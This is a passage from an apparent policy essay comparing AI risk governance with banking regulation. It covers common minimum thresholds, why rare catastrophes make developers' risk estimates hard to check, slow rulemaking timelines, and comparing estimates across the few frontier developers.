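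An AI equivalent would let developers keep their own thresholds but add a common minimum that a company's risk estimate could not override. The common cyberattack test that Anterola and colleagues propose could serve that purpose. Regulators could also adapt the comparison with interest rates by checking whether a developer gives them the same description of a risk that it gives insurers and investors.

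### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI developers also have an incentive to underestimate risk, because they benefit when their own assessments allow a release. But the methods used to catch underestimates in other industries mostly won't work for AI. Researchers could show that German banks' models were wrong because thousands of borrowers default in an ordinary year. Suppose an AI company puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 when it is really one in 100. Even if the true risk stayed constant, there would be a 60% chance of going 50 years without a catastrophe, with nothing in the record to show that the company's estimate was too low. Comparing estimates with actual losses is more promising for fraud and minor cyberattacks.

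AI also moves too fast for these timetables. Thirteen years passed between Basel II and the agreement on the output floor. Even an EPA rule that took the average time to negotiate and was published in December 2026 would have been started in early 2024, before the Seoul summit. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts several Basel III tools to AI and suggests adjusting safeguards over weeks or a few quarters instead of banking's multi-year cycles. One proposed measure multiplies a model's training compute by scores for its autonomy and its reach. Mehta compares this measure to banks' risk-weighted figures, and the similarity makes it important that someone other than the developer assigns the scores.

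Because there are so few frontier developers, a single refusal matters more than it would among hundreds of timber companies, and statistical comparisons like those in banking become unreliable. The small number also means that a regulator could quickly repeat the Basel Committee's exercise by giving every leading developer the same evidence about a hypothetical model and asking each to estimate the risk. Large differences would show how much a threshold set by a developer depends on who does the estimating, although they could not show whose estimate was right.
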